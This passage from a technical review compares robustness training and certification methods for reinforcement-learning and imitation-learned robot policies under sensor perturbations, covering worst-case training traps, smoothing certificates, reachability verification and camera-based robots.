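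RADIAL and WocaR cost more on some robots. RADIAL lost 46 per cent on Walker2d, and WocaR lost 24 per cent on Ant.

### Why training against the strongest attack goes wrong

The same group earlier proved that the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one, provided that no allowed error changes the best action. If that assumption held, worst-case training and ordinary training would have the same goal, and a loss of 72 per cent would be hard to explain. Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of training do share a goal but pursue it differently, and that worst-case training has many points where it can get stuck.

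One explanation for the lost reward is that the worst-case objective can trap training at mediocre policies. Switching from nominal to worst-case returns barely changes the return of robust policies but sharply lowers that of fragile ones. Gradient training moves only toward higher returns, so if it starts among robust but mediocre policies surrounded by fragile ones, it stays there, even when policies with higher worst-case returns lie beyond.

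They prove that such a trap can exist, using a process with two states and two actions. In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of −0.45 and moves to state 2 with 30 per cent probability, while action $b$ gives −0.1 and almost always stays in state 1. In state 2, both actions give 0.5, but $a$ usually stays there and $b$ almost always returns to state 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show either state at any time. Always choosing $a$ is best, with an average return of 1.03, compared with −0.65 for always choosing $b$.

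Suppose a policy starts out always choosing $b$. Ordinary training soon makes it choose $a$ more often in state 2, where $a$ is better. Once the policy chooses $a$ there more than about 78 per cent of the time, choosing $a$ in state 1 also becomes worthwhile, despite the immediate loss of reward, and training goes on to reach the best policy. Under attack, a policy that chooses $a$ only when it observes state 2 will be shown state 2 while it is really in state 1, where $a$ loses reward. Every small change from "always $b$" therefore lowers the worst-case return, so training never moves away from it. About a third of all starting policies end up stuck at "always $b$".

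Li and colleagues also prove that worst-case training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. After $K$ updates,

$$\text{average squared gradient} \;\le\; \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{K}} + c_2\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the error in finding the strongest adversary, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the problem. A vanishing gradient is just what one finds in a trap, so the theorem allows for bad outcomes without predicting them. It also assumes smooth gradients and a well-behaved search for the adversary, which Li and colleagues concede may not strictly hold for deep networks.

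Like the three-state example, this one is extreme because the adversary can show any state. A walking robot's landscape may or may not contain similar traps at a radius of 0.05. Li and colleagues drew their landscapes for the general case as illustrations and did not map one for a real network.

### What a milder adversary changes

BAR keeps the paths open by weakening the adversary. It trains the policy on the reading that changes its action distribution most, whether or not that change is harmful:

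$$\max_\pi\ V(\pi \circ \nu), \qquad \nu(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $V(\pi \circ \nu)$ is the return when the policy acts on the false readings. SA searches for the same reading but penalises the change in action, whereas BAR requires only that the policy still do well on that reading. This adversary does no more harm than the strongest one, so the valleys are shallower. BAR also adds the ordinary PPO objective to the loss. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise proposes regulating the attacks used in training.

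Li and colleagues tested the milder adversary and the ordinary objective separately:

| Adversary in training | Ordinary objective added? | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | No | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| Strongest | Yes | 3699 / 1130 | 4206 / 2496 | 4997 / 1086 | 5388 / 1185 |
| Milder | No | 3675 / 1037 | 4287 / 3473 | 3619 / 3337 | 3647 / 2659 |
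| Milder | Yes | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

Adding the ordinary objective recovered nearly all of the nominal return, even with the strongest adversary. On every robot except Ant, it did so without lowering the attacked return. The losses of 32 to 72 per cent therefore overstate how much return a policy must give up to be robust, since most of the lost return brought no added robustness.

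On all four robots, training against a milder adversary gave higher returns under the strongest attack found than worst-case training did. On HalfCheetah, they were three times as high. This supports the idea that worst-case training gets stuck, because if it had found the best policy for its own objective, no other method could have a higher worst-case return.

Worst-case training may also do badly because the "strongest" adversary in these experiments is only an approximation. The program collects data with exact measurements, then looks for the reading that makes PPO's objective lowest at each stored step. That objective depends on an estimated advantage, which is noisy for a single step, so the adversary may be exploiting errors in the estimate rather than weaknesses in the policy. BAR's adversary doesn't use advantages. Li and colleagues mention inexact estimates as a further reason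 why worst-case training does badly, but their experiments can't separate this effect from that of the traps.

The theory behind BAR's choice of adversary also has a gap. Li and colleagues prove that if an attacker uses gradient descent to lower the policy's return, the damage is at least proportional to the resulting change in the action distribution. BAR's adversary maximises that change directly, without using the return, so the change it finds could in principle do no damage.

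### The price of each further step

Li and colleagues also trained BAR with different weights $\kappa$ on the robust part of the loss. Larger weights lowered nominal return and raised the worst return under attack. On HalfCheetah, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered nominal return by 6 per cent, from 5133 to 4837, and raised the worst attacked return from 749 to 3181. Raising it to 1.0 lowered nominal return by another 21 per cent and added only 255 points under attack. On Ant, the step from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered nominal return by only 0.7 per cent and raised the attacked return from 439 to 1413. The step to 1.0 lowered nominal return by 10 per cent and doubled the attacked return to 2825.

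Linear control theory gives reason to expect this, because the extra cost there grows with the square of the change in gain. The result also means that BAR's shortfall against PPO was partly due to the choice of weight. With the smallest weight on HalfCheetah, or either of the smaller weights on Ant, BAR had a higher nominal return than PPO and still had a higher return under attack.

Hopper doesn't fit the pattern, since the smallest weight gave both the lowest nominal return, 2151, and the lowest attacked return. The most likely cause is random variation in training.

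### How far the numbers depend on the agent and the attack

Training the same method twice can produce very different agents, so Li and colleagues reported the median one. They ran the four attacks that need less compute on all 17 agents, picked the median agent, and ran the two learned attacks on that agent alone. Their standard deviations measure variation across 50 episodes of one agent, so they don't measure how much agents differ. Small gaps, such as BAR's 1.5 per cent lead over PPO on Walker2d, may well be noise.

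Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, retested SA, RADIAL and WocaR on three of the robots at the same radii. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, each with different settings, which took about 33,000 processor-hours in total. Their RADIAL agent on HalfCheetah never fell below a return of 4028, while the one in Li and colleagues' study fell to 1327 under six attacks, even though testing with more attackers should find lower returns.

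Selection probably explains much of this difference. Andam and colleagues searched over training settings and reported the agent that did best under attack, while Li and colleagues reported the median of 17 agents. A designer who can train and test many agents might prefer the first figure, but the median is a better guide to what one training run will produce.

Even for a single agent, the return under attack depends heavily on which attack is used. Li and colleagues' SA agent for Walker2d earned 4833 under the MAD attack, almost its nominal return, but 997 under PA-AD. Their SA agent for Hopper earned 3045 under MAD and 1286 under PA-AD. Agents from set-based training might likewise have earned much less on Hopper against a learned adversary such as PA-AD.

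### Combined and constrained penalties

Andam and colleagues also looked at why these penalties work better together. They prove that the loss under attack is at most RADIAL's term plus a multiple of the change in action probabilities, with a similar bound for WocaR. They also correct Zhang and colleagues' original bound, whose constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward at a discount factor of 0.99. Bounds with such large constants are too loose to predict the size of any effect, but adding the SA penalty to RADIAL and to WocaR raised the worst return under attack in all six comparisons.

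The SA penalty had a mixed effect on nominal return. On Walker2d, it lowered WocaR's nominal return by a quarter, from 6403 to 4800, but raised its return under the worst attack from 185 to 4444. On the same robot, it raised RADIAL's nominal return from 3114 to 4588 and its return under attack from 543 to 3977.

The paper's own methods, called RaC (for "robustness as a constraint"), adjust the penalty's weight during training. Two of them work like CAROL, with a limit on the return that an attack may remove. When methods were ranked by their lowest return under attack, a RaC method came first on every robot: 4802 on HalfCheetah, 4644 on Walker2d and 1487 on Hopper. The comparison covered eight methods and left out BAR and ATLA.

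The limit seems to have little effect. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, an attack may remove at most 20 times the largest single-step reward, since at a discount factor of 0.99 no return exceeds 100 times that reward. The bound used for RaC-SA, which builds on the SA penalty, guarantees that the loss stays within this limit only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than 0.1 per cent on average. Hardly any useful policy would meet that condition, so the weight probably keeps rising whatever the tolerance. The results also look erratic. As the tolerance rose from 10 to 20 and then 50 per cent, the HalfCheetah return of RaC-Radial, the version built on RADIAL, rose from 888 to 4680 and then fell to 3769 under the Robust Sarsa attack.

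Andam and colleagues did not include ordinary PPO, so their study doesn't directly measure how much reward is lost by making an agent robust. A rough substitute is to compare the most robust agent on each robot with the agent that had the highest nominal return. The most robust agent's nominal return was 13 per cent lower on Walker2d, 16 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 26 per cent lower on Hopper. These figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, because the highest return among eight agents is partly due to luck.

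Hopper remains the hardest of these robots to protect. The RaC-Radial agent still lost 43 per cent of its nominal return under the worst attack, and every other agent in the two studies lost more. A one-legged robot has little chance of recovering from a badly timed push of its leg, so much of this loss may be unavoidable at a radius of 0.075. But no one has computed the best possible worst-case return for Hopper, so training may still be far from it.

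## What can be proved about a finished policy?

An attack on a finished policy can only lower the upper bound on its worst-case return. Raising the lower bound requires a certificate. The weakest kind covers a single decision, proving that for every reading near a given state, the action stays the same or changes by at most a stated amount. The hand-written drone policy has such a certificate, since errors of up to 0.1 shift its action by at most 0.08, but that alone doesn't show whether the drone hits the ground. A stronger certificate puts a lower bound on the return of a whole episode. This bound usually holds only with high probability, because it is based on a sample of test runs. The strongest kind proves that the system stays inside a computed reachable set, which also gives a bound on the return.

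Stronger proofs need more information. Certifying an action requires only the network, while certifying a return also requires many runs of the policy. Computing a reachable set requires a model of the physics, which Yang and colleagues learned from data.

### Actions that stay the same

A game-playing agent picks from a short list of buttons, so its action can stay exactly the same when the observation changes a little. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify this with randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation many times, average the network's value for each action, and choose the action with the highest average. The averages change only slowly as the observation changes. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no error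 smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big]$$

can change the action. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and averages of 0.70 and 0.60, the certified radius $r$ is 0.014. More noise does not always increase the radius, because it also pulls the averages together. If doubling $\sigma$ moved them to 0.67 and 0.63, the radius would fall to 0.011.

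This radius limits the length of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared components), not the size of each component. The difference is large for images. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 greyscale image by 1/255 gives an error of length 0.33, about 24 times the radius in the example.

The certification rate is the share of time steps at which the certified radius reaches a given size. Wu and colleagues compared agents from nine training methods on games including Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and Pong. Freeway agents were much easier to certify than Pong agents. They tolerated noise of up to $\sigma = 1$, and raising $\sigma$ steadily increased the certified radius of agents trained with RADIAL or the SA penalty, but hardly increased it for agents from ordinary or adversarial training. In Pong, only noise between about 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents, and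 the radius rose and fell in a regular pattern as the ball moved.

A high certification rate guarantees little about the return. If an agent's actions are certified at 99 per cent of the steps in a 1,000-step game, an adversary may still change ten of them, and after the first change the game may reach states that nobody has checked. But many changed actions do no harm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a Pong player's moves matter much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. Requiring every action to stay the same is therefore stricter than requiring a good score. A drone with continuous thrust could hardly ever meet that requirement, since almost any error changes the action a little.

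Wu and colleagues also use the action certificates to compute a lower bound on the return. Their program follows the game from a known start. Wherever the allowed error exceeds the certified radius, it branches into every action that the error could trigger. The bound is the lowest return on any branch. This requires a deterministic game, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. With two possible actions at each step, 20 uncertified steps give about a million branches. The program reduces the work by pruning branches and reusing earlier results. On Freeway the bound often equalled the return under an actual attack, so no tighter bound was possible in those cases. On Pong it was above zero only for small errors.

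### Adding noise to prove a bound on the return

Kumar and colleagues skip the individual actions and certify the return directly. Their smoothed policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation and acts on the result. The adversary may choose its errors in response to everything that has happened so far, but their total length over the whole episode must stay within a budget $B$. Suppose the smoothed policy succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it. Then under any such attack

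$$\text{probability of success} \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

The guarantee works because the noise partly hides the attack. An error shifts the bell curve of possible readings, but if the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the two curves overlap a lot. Anything that happens often under one must then happen fairly often under the other. The proof is harder when the adversary reacts during the game, because its errors then depend on earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an adversary can do no more harm than the worst case in which the whole budget goes into one component of the first observation. They also construct a task in which an attack does exactly this much harm, so improving the bound requires assumptions about the task.

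To bound an average return, they apply the formula to every possible score. Suppose a smoothed policy scores 100 in 70 per cent of its runs, 60 in 25 per cent and 0 in the remaining 5 per cent:

| | No attack | Guaranteed at $B = 0.5\,\sigma$ | Guaranteed at $B = \sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring at least 60 | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| Chance of scoring 100 | 70% | 51% | 32% |
| Average return | 85 | 73 | 57 |

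In practice the designer has to estimate the first column from test runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and a 95 per cent confidence level, which means lowering each estimated chance by about 1.4 percentage points before applying the formula.

The tests covered Freeway, a single round of Pong, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In Pong and pole balancing, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return was higher than the return of ordinary agents under an actual attack, so the smoothed agents are more robust at those attack budgets. The smoothed agents also did far better under attack than the bound guaranteed, but the attack may have been weak, because smoothed agents are hard to attack.

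### What the noise costs

Noise in the readings lowers the return even without an attack. In the stable linear plant with $a = 0.8$ and a gain of 0.46, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $0.51\,\sigma^2$ to the nominal cost of 1.37, an increase of 37 per cent at $\sigma = 1$. Lowering the gain to about 0.28, which suits the noisier readings, reduces the increase to 22 per cent.

Smoothing degrades performance especially when a sensor is slightly wrong all the time. An error of $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps has a total length of $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, so keeping the ratio $B/\sigma$ at 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. For an error of 0.1 over 100 steps, the standard deviation is 1. Without noise, the worst attack with errors of that size would add only $0.51\,\epsilon^2$ to the controller's cost, or 0.4 per cent. Before the designer retunes the gain, the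 noise adds $T$ times as much to the cost as the attack would. A linear plant is a bad case for smoothing because its controller never reacts abruptly to a small error. A neural policy may, and smoothing can then prevent real damage.

These certificates weaken as episodes get longer because of the same square root. One round of Pong takes about 100 steps, and Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates do not scale to the full game. Wu and colleagues allow an error of length $\epsilon$ at every step, and their bound has the same factor, $\sqrt{H}$, when they smooth a whole episode of $H$ steps. For example, when $\epsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, the bound guarantees only that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack.

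The noise lowers reward more in some games than in others. Freeway agents tolerate a great deal of it and Pong agents very little. Training with noise, as Kumar and colleagues did, reduces this drop but does not remove it, because the noise hides real information about the state. The certificate also applies only to the policy that acts with the noise, so it no longer holds if a designer switches the noise off to recover the lost reward.

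### Certificates for a cautious designer

An average can hide a few disastrous runs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore bounds a different quantity, the exponential utility of the return $R$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \;\approx\; \text{average return} + \frac{\beta}{2} \times \text{variance}$$

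A negative $\beta$ penalises variation. Suppose one policy always earns 0.88, and another earns 0 in one run out of ten and 1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.90, but at $\beta = -0.6$ its utility is 0.87, while the first policy's is still 0.88, so a cautious designer prefers the first.

The method builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds the lower bound by direct optimisation instead of working through the possible scores one at a time. The program runs the smoothed policy many times and calculates how far an attack within the budget could shift the distribution of noisy observations. It then searches for the worst distribution of returns within that distance, a convex problem in two unknowns that standard software solves quickly. The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. For the two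 measures of error in the experiments, Kumar and colleagues' proof seems to justify this assumption, since it shows that spreading the budget over later steps does no more harm.

Policies trained with a negative $\beta$ generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained on the average return, especially at large perturbation budgets. This held even when the certificate was for the average return. But too much caution in training lowered the bounds. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, the bounds rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and then fell at −0.8.

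A machine-replacement task suggests why. The machine wears out faster as it ages, and the agent decides at each step whether to pay 2 for maintenance or wait and risk paying 5 if the machine fails. The best policy services the machine once its wear passes some threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. The paper's explanation is that early maintenance makes the decision less likely to change when the reading is wrong. This is incomplete, because a wrong reading near the threshold can change the decision wherever the threshold lies. A lower threshold also makes a mistaken decision to wait less harmful, since a machine that misses its service at moderate wear is still some way from failure. The agent pays for unnecessary maintenance if the threshold is very low.

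Each curve in these experiments appears to come from a single trained policy, so random variation in training could explain the drop at −0.8 in any one task. But the same rise and fall also appeared in pole balancing and machine replacement, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Error boxes that fit the policy

All these certificates treat an error of a given size as equally serious in every component and every state, which can be badly wrong. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested a PPO policy for Hopper, which had a return of 3548, by adding a constant error of 0.4 to one reading at a time. The return barely changed when the error was in the torso's angle (3584), but it fell to 1094 when the error was in the torso's height and to 415 when it was in the torso's rotation speed.

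Their proposal is to replace the uniform box with one whose width differs between components and changes from state to state. The designer states how much discounted return an attack may remove, and the program looks for the largest boxes that respect this tolerance. An exact solution is out of reach, so Chen and colleagues approximate the loss at each state with a quadratic function of the error. The half-width for component $i$ is then

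$$r_i(s) = \frac{c - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

where $g_i$ measures how quickly a small error in that component starts to reduce the return, $M_i$ limits how much the loss then accelerates, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the tolerance. Readings that hardly matter get wide boxes. $M_i$ also includes a penalty for changing the policy's actions, because an attack can lead the robot into states it would not normally visit. Without this penalty, a HalfCheetah policy with a tolerance of 20 lost 285.

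This method evaluates a policy but does not certify it. Chen and colleagues tested four training methods on three robots at four tolerances. The largest loss under four attacks stayed within the tolerance in 77 per cent of the 48 cases, but the worst overshoots were large, such as a loss of 128 with a tolerance of 40. The tolerance also applies to discounted return, which gives little weight to anything after the first few hundred steps. On Hopper, one attack on the SA agent reduced the discounted return by 12 per cent but the undiscounted return by 63 per cent, presumably because the robot fell late in the episode.

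The results do change how one should read earlier trade-off curves, which compare training methods at a fixed perturbation radius. The table gives discounted returns on HalfCheetah, the lowest of four attacks at each radius:

| Training | No error | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 422 | 337 | 168 | 100 | 22 |
| SA | 349 | 349 | 348 | 340 | 338 |

Compared with standard training, robust training lowers the return by 17 per cent when readings are exact, gives the same return at a radius just below 0.05, and more than triples it at 0.15, the radius that most studies use for this robot. Whether robust training is worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on the radius, which researchers have mostly chosen by convention. The uniform box also applies the same radius to every reading, although one or two sensitive readings may account for most of the damage. The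 methods could rank differently on a robot with a very accurate height sensor and a poor speed sensor.

To compare policies for an actual robot, a designer would need a box that matches the measured accuracy of each of the robot's sensors. Boxes fitted to each policy aren't enough by themselves, because they differ between policies, while a real sensor makes the same errors whichever policy uses it. Fitted boxes are better for finding out which sensors a policy depends on.

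### How far reachability programs can go

Programs that compute reachable sets can take such sensor-specific boxes as input, and their proofs involve no added noise. They also face much tighter limits on the system. The latest annual competition for neural network controllers, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, had four programs and twelve benchmark systems. The largest controllers had fewer than 1,000 neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs. Some results show the range:

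| System | State variables | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 6 | 50 | All four programs proved it safe, each in under 4 seconds |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds and JuliaReach 14 minutes; CORA failed |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 50 | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach failed |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA took 227 seconds, for a smaller starting set |
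| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No program succeeded |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a controller is to verify. The drone has three times as many as the pole on a cart, but the pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the program has to pass the set of possible states through the network 500 times, and the excess builds up. CORA verified the pole's controller only after the starting range of each variable was reduced to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. JuliaReach could verify the drone only from a starting range a hundred times narrower in each direction.

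Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking task to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The rule can't be the only cause, because CORA's enclosure grew out of control before the program needed the rule. JuliaReach proved the task safe when the spacecraft's range of starting speeds was halved.

Progress has slowed, and the programs solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach solved some of them several times faster. None of the twelve systems includes sensor errors at every step. Wendl and colleagues did include such errors, but only in systems with up to six state variables.

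A proof can also depend on details of the model that seem minor. Three of the four programs proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into the required range in time, with each action held for 0.05 seconds as the benchmark specifies. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same controller failed.

Verification programs still can't handle policies for walking robots, even though the networks are small enough. The Hopper policies Chen and colleagues tested have 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, well within the competition's range. But an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the forces on the robot change abruptly every time the foot lands or lifts off. A set of possible states soon includes some with the foot on the ground and some with it in the air, and the program has to track both.

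## What does robustness cost robots that act on camera images?

The walking robots' policies have about a dozen inputs, while even a small camera image has tens of thousands. Unlike the walking robots, robots that steer by camera tend to learn by copying a person who drives the car or moves the arm. The network learns to match the person's action for each image, much as a classifier learns labels. But its mistakes affect how a machine moves, so its accuracy on test images doesn't fully measure how well the robot works.

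### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured how much performance a small four-wheeled robot loses when it is trained to be robust. An operator switches the robot on and off with gestures, and while it is on, it follows the operator from about a metre away. One network recognises the gestures in camera images. A second network turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven motions.

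The gesture network received adversarial training at radii of 1 and 2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For the laser network, interval bounds guarantee that it never drives the robot forward when an obstacle is within 20 cm. Higher safety levels extend this guarantee to more combinations of laser readings.

| Network | Training | Validation accuracy (%) | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4 | 2 misread gestures |
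| | Radius 1 | 92.8 | 2 misread gestures |
| | Radius 2 | 71.9 | 18 misread gestures |
| Following | Ordinary | 84.7 | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| | Safety level 1 | 76.8 | 5 of 7 |
| | Safety level 2 | 73.4 | 4 of 7 |
| | Safety level 3 | 53.2 | 0 of 7 |

Nobody attacked the robot in these scenarios, so robust training had little chance to help. Lechner and colleagues found readings that made the ordinary laser network drive forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead, but such readings never came up on the robot.

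The result at radius 2 looks more like failed training than a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Under attack, that network labelled only 32.5 per cent of its training images correctly, while always answering "idle" would have scored about 45 per cent. A likely reason is that little beyond the last layers of the pretrained network was trained. In *Learning Verifiable Representations*, Lechner (2022) trained all the layers of the same type of network at radius 2, and the network reached 98.7 per cent on clean validation images and 96.0 per cent under attack.

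### The loss appears in new conditions

Those validation images came from the same time and place as the training images. On 459 images from another time and place, the same network scored 76.0 per cent, while the ordinarily trained network scored 93.5 per cent. That gap is more than 17 points, compared with less than one point on the validation images.

Driving shows the same pattern. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models on gestures, laser following and driving, to see whether newer methods had reduced the cost. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions and stronger limits on the weights. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.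 The driving networks predict the road's curvature from a camera image, and their training footage came from summer and winter. Lechner gives the number of simulated runs out of 100 in which the car left the road:

| Network | Training radius | Summer | Winter | Autumn | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 78 |
| | 8 | 12 | 51 | 85 | 87 |
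| Large convolutional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| | 8 | 19 | 20 | 86 | 94 |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| | 1 | 0 | 2 | 43 | 69 |
| | 8 | 4 | 5 | 78 | 64 |

Tests in summer and winter alone would have suggested that robustness at radius 1 barely hurt performance. The larger network and the transformer helped a great deal at radius 8 in winter, but hardly at all in autumn. The table seems to show one trained network per setting, so small differences may be noise, but radius 1 increased autumn crashes for all five designs in the thesis.

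### How large is "an order of magnitude"?

Lechner and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighed the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". They give no formula for this ratio, but their explanation compares the single-digit improvements from newer methods with the accuracy lost to adversarial training. This comparison shows how much of the accuracy loss remains, not how much robustness is gained per point of accuracy lost.

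Even on this reading, the ratio of accuracy lost to accuracy recovered varies widely. At safety level 1, ordinary-width laser networks lost 8.1 points of accuracy, and making them about 16 times larger recovered 3.6, a ratio of about 2. At safety level 3, they lost 31.4 points and the larger size recovered 2.1, a ratio of 15.

Training a mid-sized gesture network (ResNet50) at radius 4 raised its accuracy under a radius-8 attack from 2.3 to 77.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the new images from 93.5 to 68.6 per cent. The network gained three points of robustness for every point of accuracy it lost, but a robot sees ordinary images all the time and may never be attacked. Taking these figures at face value, the robust network would make fewer mistakes overall only if attacks affected more than a quarter of the images. For most robots, that threshold supports the paper's practical advice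 better than the three-to-one ratio does.

The results for one network in the 2022 study contradict the general conclusion. The largest vision transformer, trained at radius 8 with weight perturbation, scored 88.9 per cent on new images and 89.7 per cent under attack. The same design with ordinary training scored 85.9 per cent on new images and 20.8 per cent under attack. The three-point gain on new images is within the variation between training runs, and a smaller transformer with ordinary training reached 94.1 per cent. But even compared with the best network with ordinary training, the loss on new images was about five points, which is much smaller than the 69-point gain under attack rather than an order of magnitude larger.

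### Why a small rise in average error can cause a crash

The effect of an error depends on when it occurs and what it triggers. Lechner distinguishes between transient errors, which are isolated; conditional errors, which cluster in one kind of situation; and systematic errors, which are spread evenly over all inputs.

Suppose a car's camera takes 30 images per second and its network misses an obstacle in 1 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, a majority vote over five images is wrong about once in 100,000 votes. But if one wrong output is enough to switch a robot on, or to make an arm drop a heavy object, the same error rate causes an accident about every three seconds. Errors that cluster are also dangerous, because 1 per cent of a ten-minute drive could be six seconds of wrong steering in a single bend, and a vote over five images would not correct that.

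The gesture network's errors were scattered across the scenarios, and each one mattered because it switched the robot's mode. At safety levels 1 and 2, the laser network failed only while driving forward, for example around boxes and in a narrow hallway. Training had ruled out forward motion close to obstacles, and this restriction seems to have carried over to gaps that the robot could have driven through safely.

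One error can also lead to more. Recordings of a careful human driver contain few images of a car about to leave the road, so after one bad steering command, a network trained on them faces a view it has hardly trained on. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobustVLA* that errors can therefore grow with the square of an episode's length when a policy learns from fixed recordings, but only linearly when it can practise recovering. If a network that is on course has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about 370 bad steps on average when the network never recovers, and one when it always recovers immediately.

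### Set-based training behind a frozen camera network

If a robot's camera slips slightly on its mount, every image shifts. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use set-based training to limit how much such a shift changes a robot arm's commands. Their visuomotor policy, which turns images into movements, learns household tasks by imitation in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms.

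Pretrained image networks with fixed weights turn the images from two cameras into 1,024 numbers, which a linear layer compresses to 32. A small network takes these 32 numbers, the arm's position readings and a code for the task, and outputs the next ten commands.

To choose the size of the input set, Huang and colleagues shifted one camera by up to 1 degree and 1 mm along each axis and recorded how far the 32 numbers moved. In 95 per cent of the calibration states, none moved by more than 0.240, so they drew a box of that half-width around each representation. Training passes the box through the small network as a zonotope and minimises

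$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \bar\rho - r_{\text{target}})$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average relative width of the action enclosures. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the width exceeds its target and falls otherwise. The logarithmic penalty of Wendl and colleagues always rewards a narrower action set, but this one stops once the average width reaches the target.

The set has to start at the 32 numbers because a set of pixel values would pass through every layer of the image networks, and the excess would accumulate until the enclosure was useless. Pixel boxes also describe camera movement badly, because a slight turn can change a pixel beside an edge from black to white, and a box wide enough to allow for that contains many images that no camera position could produce. Even the 1,024 uncompressed numbers were too many. The policy succeeded in about half its runs with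 a loose width target and never with tighter ones, although its enclosures met those targets.

### What the bound covers

The box is used in training, while the guarantee comes from a separate statistical test called split conformal calibration. Huang and colleagues took 200 starting positions and drew one random camera shift for each. They recorded the largest change in any movement command over 16 states per start, and used the second largest of the 200 results as the bound. For a new start and a new shift drawn in the same way, the largest change has at least a 99 per cent chance of staying within the bound.

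On the task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the median bound over three training runs was 0.191 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.111 with set-based training. If commands run from −1 to 1, as is usual in this simulator, 0.111 is about 6 per cent of the range. Adversarial training inside the same box gave 0.138, and one of its three policies fell short of the required 85 per cent success rate.

This is a weaker guarantee than a certificate. It covers random camera shifts, so the worst shift in the range may change the commands more. No proof connects the camera's position to the box, and in one of the three runs the box contained the true shift in representation for only 76 per cent of the test starts. The 16 states came from recorded runs with an unshifted camera, so the bound does not cover states the arm would reach after acting on several shifted images. The bound also leaves out lighting,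 moved objects and the gripper.

In the experiment, set-based training made the policy steadier, but most of the improvement in the enclosures probably came from easier verification. The enclosures shrank by a factor of about 200, while the largest change an attack could find inside the box shrank only by a factor of 4 to 6.

### Task success with and without sets

Huang and colleagues also trained one policy of each kind for all ten tasks, with image augmentation (small random shifts and rotations of the training images) in both cases. The table shows a selection, with success over 50 runs per condition:

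| Task | Success without sets, camera exact / shifted (%) | Success with sets, camera exact / shifted (%) | Bound without sets | Bound with sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl in drawer | 98 / 100 | 94 / 92 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| Book in caddy | 96 / 84 | 96 / 92 | 0.163 | 0.050 |
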